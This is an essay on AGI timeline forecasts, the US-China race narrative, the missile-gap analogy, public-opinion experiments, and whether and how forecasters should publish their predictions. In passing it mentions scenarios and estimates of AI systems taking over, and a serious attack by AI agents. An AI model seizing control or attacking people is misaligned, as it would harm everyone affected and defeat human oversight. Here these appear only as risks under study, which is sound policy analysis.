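In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and that superintelligence would give whoever built it a decisive military advantage. He wanted the United States to spend a trillion dollars on computing and power to beat China. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Transformer reports that the fund manages over $1.5 billion, so his forecast quickly attracted money to the industries he said would matter.

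The essay's effect on policy is harder to establish. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes it as reportedly influential in American policy circles. Later in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Aschenbrenner may have strengthened the case for beating China, but he did not start it. The Biden administration had imposed its first broad controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

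In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. They wrote two endings. In one, the United States and China race and AI eventually takes over. In the other, the leading developer slows down. They stressed that the scenario was a prediction, not a recommendation.

*AI 2027* attracted much more attention than its team had expected. Eli Lifland, a member of the team, said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the title was part of the reason many people focused on the date. Some were annoyed to learn that 2027 was the year the team considered most likely and that its median forecasts were later. Lifland was also disappointed that few people had written good alternative scenarios. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a commentary from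 the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, dismissed the scenario as speculative science fiction.

Readers drew different lessons from AI 2027, which warned against racing to build AI. Lifland believes it brought people into AI safety with a clearer idea of the danger. But in May 2025 Vice President JD Vance, who said he had read it, was still worried about losing the race. When Ross Douthat of The New York Times asked him whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause.

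Kokotajlo and Lifland have since changed their forecasts several times. In the table, an "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A "superhuman AI researcher" is an AI that such a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The dates are medians, so each forecaster thought the milestone was equally likely to come before or after that date.

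| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029, AGI in 2030 | Automated coder in 2032, AGI in 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

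The forecasts moved later at first, partly because outside critics had found faults in the team's model. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised that figure to about 75% when more data came in. By then, the forecasts were moving earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder more than a year earlier.

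The November change was a response to METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from the report that the use of AI had made AI progress 1.7 times as fast as before, a level reached five months earlier than in the scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. The evidence is less precise than the new dates suggest. METR estimated that Anthropic's total speedup was a factor of two, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. The update's methods gave dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

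The team also called for an industry-wide pause or a much slower pace. It assumed no such slowdown in its forecast, so it hopes to prevent what it predicted. Others reached similar conclusions that month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause, though many people remained sceptical.

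### Is China racing?

Aschenbrenner's argument for speed needed more than a short timeline. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four assumptions behind the view that a country should race to AGI:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- The country that controls it could dominate all others.
- It matters greatly to national security which country that is.
- Some other country is racing too, or is likely to.

A forecast supports only the first of the four premises in the argument for racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the conclusion even if all four are true, because racing increases the chance of war and of losing control of AI, either of which would harm the winner too. They concede that racing might make sense against an opponent who was certain to race, but they think no opponent is certain to race and a country can influence what its opponent does.

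Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, disputes the fourth assumption. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that the story of a race between the United States and China began as a fiction and largely remains one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) repeats his reasoning that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win". In his view, the real race to AGI is between American companies.

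As evidence, he and Kristy Loke report in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that the government wants AI mainly for economic growth. Transformer adds that China's main plan for AI does not mention AGI and that the government has not tried to pool the country's computing power, as a national AGI project would probably require. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

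This evidence is good but not conclusive. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the paper that Transformer's article is based on, so the two accounts are not independent. A government might also keep a military project out of its published plans. The heads of several Chinese companies have said they want to build AGI, so an American company could be right that a Chinese competitor is only months behind, even if the Chinese state is not trying to win a race.

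Claims about a race are also useful to people who want less regulation. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for giving up rules to gain speed.

Politicians can cite a close rival as a reason to hurry even when they think the breakthrough is far off. The Trump administration still describes AI development as a race, although several of its officials reject the idea that AGI is near. For those officials, winning means having the world run on American technology.

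Publicly claiming that a race is under way could also help start one. Matthew Rendall and two colleagues argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet seem determined to reach superintelligence first, but that the United States could provoke it into trying. In the summer of 2025 the American government published an AI plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai at the time, where a Chinese participant said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

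### The missile gap

Belfield compared the fear of a German bomb to the missile gap, another race that turned out to be imaginary. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, American intelligence analysts warned that it could have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged them by boasting that Soviet factories were producing missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed the launch sites, the analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 missiles. The Soviet Union actually had four, fewer than the United States.

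The analysts had estimated what the Soviet Union could build, and many people took this as a forecast of what it would build. Someone who infers from the skill of Chinese engineers that China is racing to build AGI could make the same mistake. Correcting the estimate did not end the American build-up, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. As with the mistaken belief in a German lead, better information came when people already had other reasons to continue.

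Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles, so photographs cannot show as easily whether a rival is ahead. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests monitoring how much electricity Chinese data centres use and how many chips smugglers bring in. Those figures could reveal a large national project, but not what its researchers had discovered. Governments can also underestimate a rival, as American officials did with the first Soviet atomic bomb, so the missile gap is a reason to check claims about China rather than assume they are false.

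### How the public responds to a nearer date

Some people publish short timelines hoping that an alarmed public will demand safety rules. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested part of this idea in March 2024. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, with a different date for each group (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth group read no forecast.

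UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs, and did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Reading any of the three forecasts made people somewhat more concerned on average but did not change which policies they supported. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss on its own. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports the researchers' guess that people found the distant date more believable.

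If the groups were equal in size, each had about 600 people, enough to detect a large effect but not a very small one. The forecasts were also about jobs, and a forecast that AI might kill people could have a different effect. So could a forecast that people hear repeatedly from someone they trust.

Other experiments have tested warnings without varying the date. In one with more than 10,000 participants, accounts of future AI catastrophes made people more concerned, but present harms such as bias and disinformation still worried them more, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an American experiment with several messages about competition with China. Most had little effect, but a warning about the risks of an arms race reduced support for more US investment in military AI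 by 27%.

Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most American voters in an April 2026 poll preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead. The firm had found a similar majority among 2,299 voters in March 2025, before *AI 2027* came out. If most people already want stricter rules, expecting a breakthrough sooner can't increase that majority as much. It might still make people care more about the issue when they vote, which none of these surveys measured.

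### Should safety work aim at the short timeline?

People who work on AI safety plan around forecasts. If AI will take over AI research next year, there is little point in persuading school pupils to study AI safety. But if that is 20 years away, work aimed at results within a year may be wasted.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. To estimate how much good someone could do, it multiplies how much they could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by how good the future would be without one. It estimates that this future would be 30% to 50% better if automation came in 2035 rather than 2027, because society would have longer to prepare and a small group would be less likely to seize power. Reducing the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as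 much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

Forethought concludes that work to prevent a takeover probably does the most good if the automation of AI research is two to ten years away. Researchers who can start immediately should focus on the nearer end of that range, and funders on the further end, because spending large sums well takes time. Efforts to improve the future in other ways probably achieve the most if automation is more than ten years away.

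These conclusions cover only how much good the work would do in each case, so people also need to consider how likely each date is. Suppose someone gives the 2027 date a 60% chance and the 2035 date a 40% chance, and could reduce the risk by 1 point in whichever case they prepare for. If the future would be 1.4 times as good with the later date, preparing for 2027 scores 0.6 and preparing for 2035 scores 0.56. This person has almost as much reason to prepare for 2035 as for 2027, even though they think automation will probably come by 2027.

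Forethought calls its note rough, and some of its figures depend on political judgements. For example, it rates the future lower with the 2045 date mainly because China and other authoritarian states would probably have more influence by then. A practical argument for starting with urgent work is that people can turn to slower projects later if AI takes longer than expected. This argument is weaker for building a research community or negotiating a treaty, because nobody can rush these at the end.

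### Publishing or keeping quiet

Publishing a short timeline gives people outside the AI companies time to prepare. Before *AI 2027* appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within about five years, so the main competitors already thought AGI might be close. Legislators, schools and hospitals had more to learn from the paper. They also change slowly, so they need to hear about a possible breakthrough before anyone can be sure of it.

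A researcher who privately expects AI to take over within a year but tells the public there is no hurry is lying, and is taking a decision away from everyone else who would be affected. Withholding the forecast is less serious than lying, but is hard to defend when the researcher's own company is creating the danger.

It is less clear whether openness creates pressure for rules. Menon and Zhang's results suggest that a date alone does little. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 seems to have done much more, perhaps because Coxon worked on the models and gave up a job to speak. But this is only one case, and a serious attack by AI agents had already made people nervous.

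The best argument for keeping quiet is that a forecast might persuade a new competitor to join the race. Most of China's advisers doubt that AGI is near, so a convincing American forecast could change their minds. If they also thought that the United States would use AGI to dominate China, they might recommend a crash programme. But they can already see what American models do and how much American companies spend on data centres. Silence can also give a secret away, as it did during the Second World War, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American work on fission had vanished from the journals. Withholding a forecast probably delays a determined rival very little, though publicising it loudly may still help those in Beijing who want a race.

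False alarms are a more certain harm. In early 2026 Kokotajlo gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Even when such odds are correct, the predicted event fails to happen four times out of five, and the public may stop listening. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Yet the forecasts in *AI 2027* looked too early for only part of the time since its publication. If the forecasters had withdrawn their warning when their median estimates moved later, they would have had to issue it again within months.

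A report can state its conclusion and withhold the details, as METR's redacted report on Anthropic does. This gives competitors less to copy, but they still learn who is ahead, and readers have to trust METR's judgement.

### Ways to publish a forecast

Forecasters who publish can give a spread of probabilities instead of a single date. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave an automated coder about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and about a 25% chance of arriving after the late 2030s. His median was 2032, but people who hear only that date don't learn how likely he thought a much earlier or later arrival was.

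Medians can also mislead when they are added together. Suppose AGI requires two successive stages, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each stage is one year, which adds up to two years, but there is only a 36% chance that both stages will be that quick. The median for the whole project is 11 years, which is how long it takes if one stage is quick and the other is slow.

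Arithmetic like this supports giving a spread of dates, as does the experience of *AI 2027*, whose title drew attention to one year. Menon and Zhang compared only single dates, so their experiment can't show whether people understand a spread better or respond to it more sensibly. A spread doesn't help if journalists pick one number from it. Lifland recalls that journalists attributed his figures to Kokotajlo, although the graphs were labelled correctly.

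Giving several forecasters' figures would at least show that they disagree. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked three groups when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among people with a strong forecasting record and 2037 among the public.

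Forecasters can also describe the dangers of AI as well as its capabilities. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, expecting AGI sooner makes countries more careful only if they think a disaster would harm them badly. A forecast that mentions only what AI will be able to do may therefore encourage haste. In the experiments, warnings of catastrophe raised public concern, but none of the participants were developing AI. Vance's answer to Douthat suggests that describing the danger may not be enough to make readers more careful if they expect a rival to continue regardless.

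Reporting general progress without ranking competitors has better support. In Hill and Stein's experiment, biologists told of a likely rival planned to work faster and check less. In some race models, publishing each team's capabilities also makes disaster more likely. But the experiment measured only what biologists said they would do, and AI companies already know a good deal about each other, so leaving out rankings may help less in AI.

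Leaving out names also makes it harder to know whether a rival has slowed down, and that knowledge is valuable in models where a disaster would harm everyone. An outside evaluator could publish the pace of the industry as a whole and separately confirm whether each company had kept to the limit it promised. With only a few companies at the frontier, competitors might still guess who was ahead.

Finally, a developer can attach a commitment to its forecast. A company might announce that it will delay its next training run by three months if outside evaluators give AI at least a 50% chance of automating AI research within a year and its main rivals also delay. Readers would then know why the company published the forecast, and rivals would have less reason to think it was declaring an intention to automate AI research first. The argument for such commitments comes mainly from the models in which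 developers stop if they expect others to stop.

The record of such commitments is mixed. OpenAI could judge for itself whether a rival had met the conditions in OpenAI's charter, and Anthropic responded to its own forecast in November mostly by planning closer supervision. A commitment would be more believable if the company made it while the breakthrough still seemed distant and let someone else decide when the conditions had been met. Independent forecasters such as Kokotajlo and Lifland have no training runs to delay, so they can only recommend that AI companies make such commitments.
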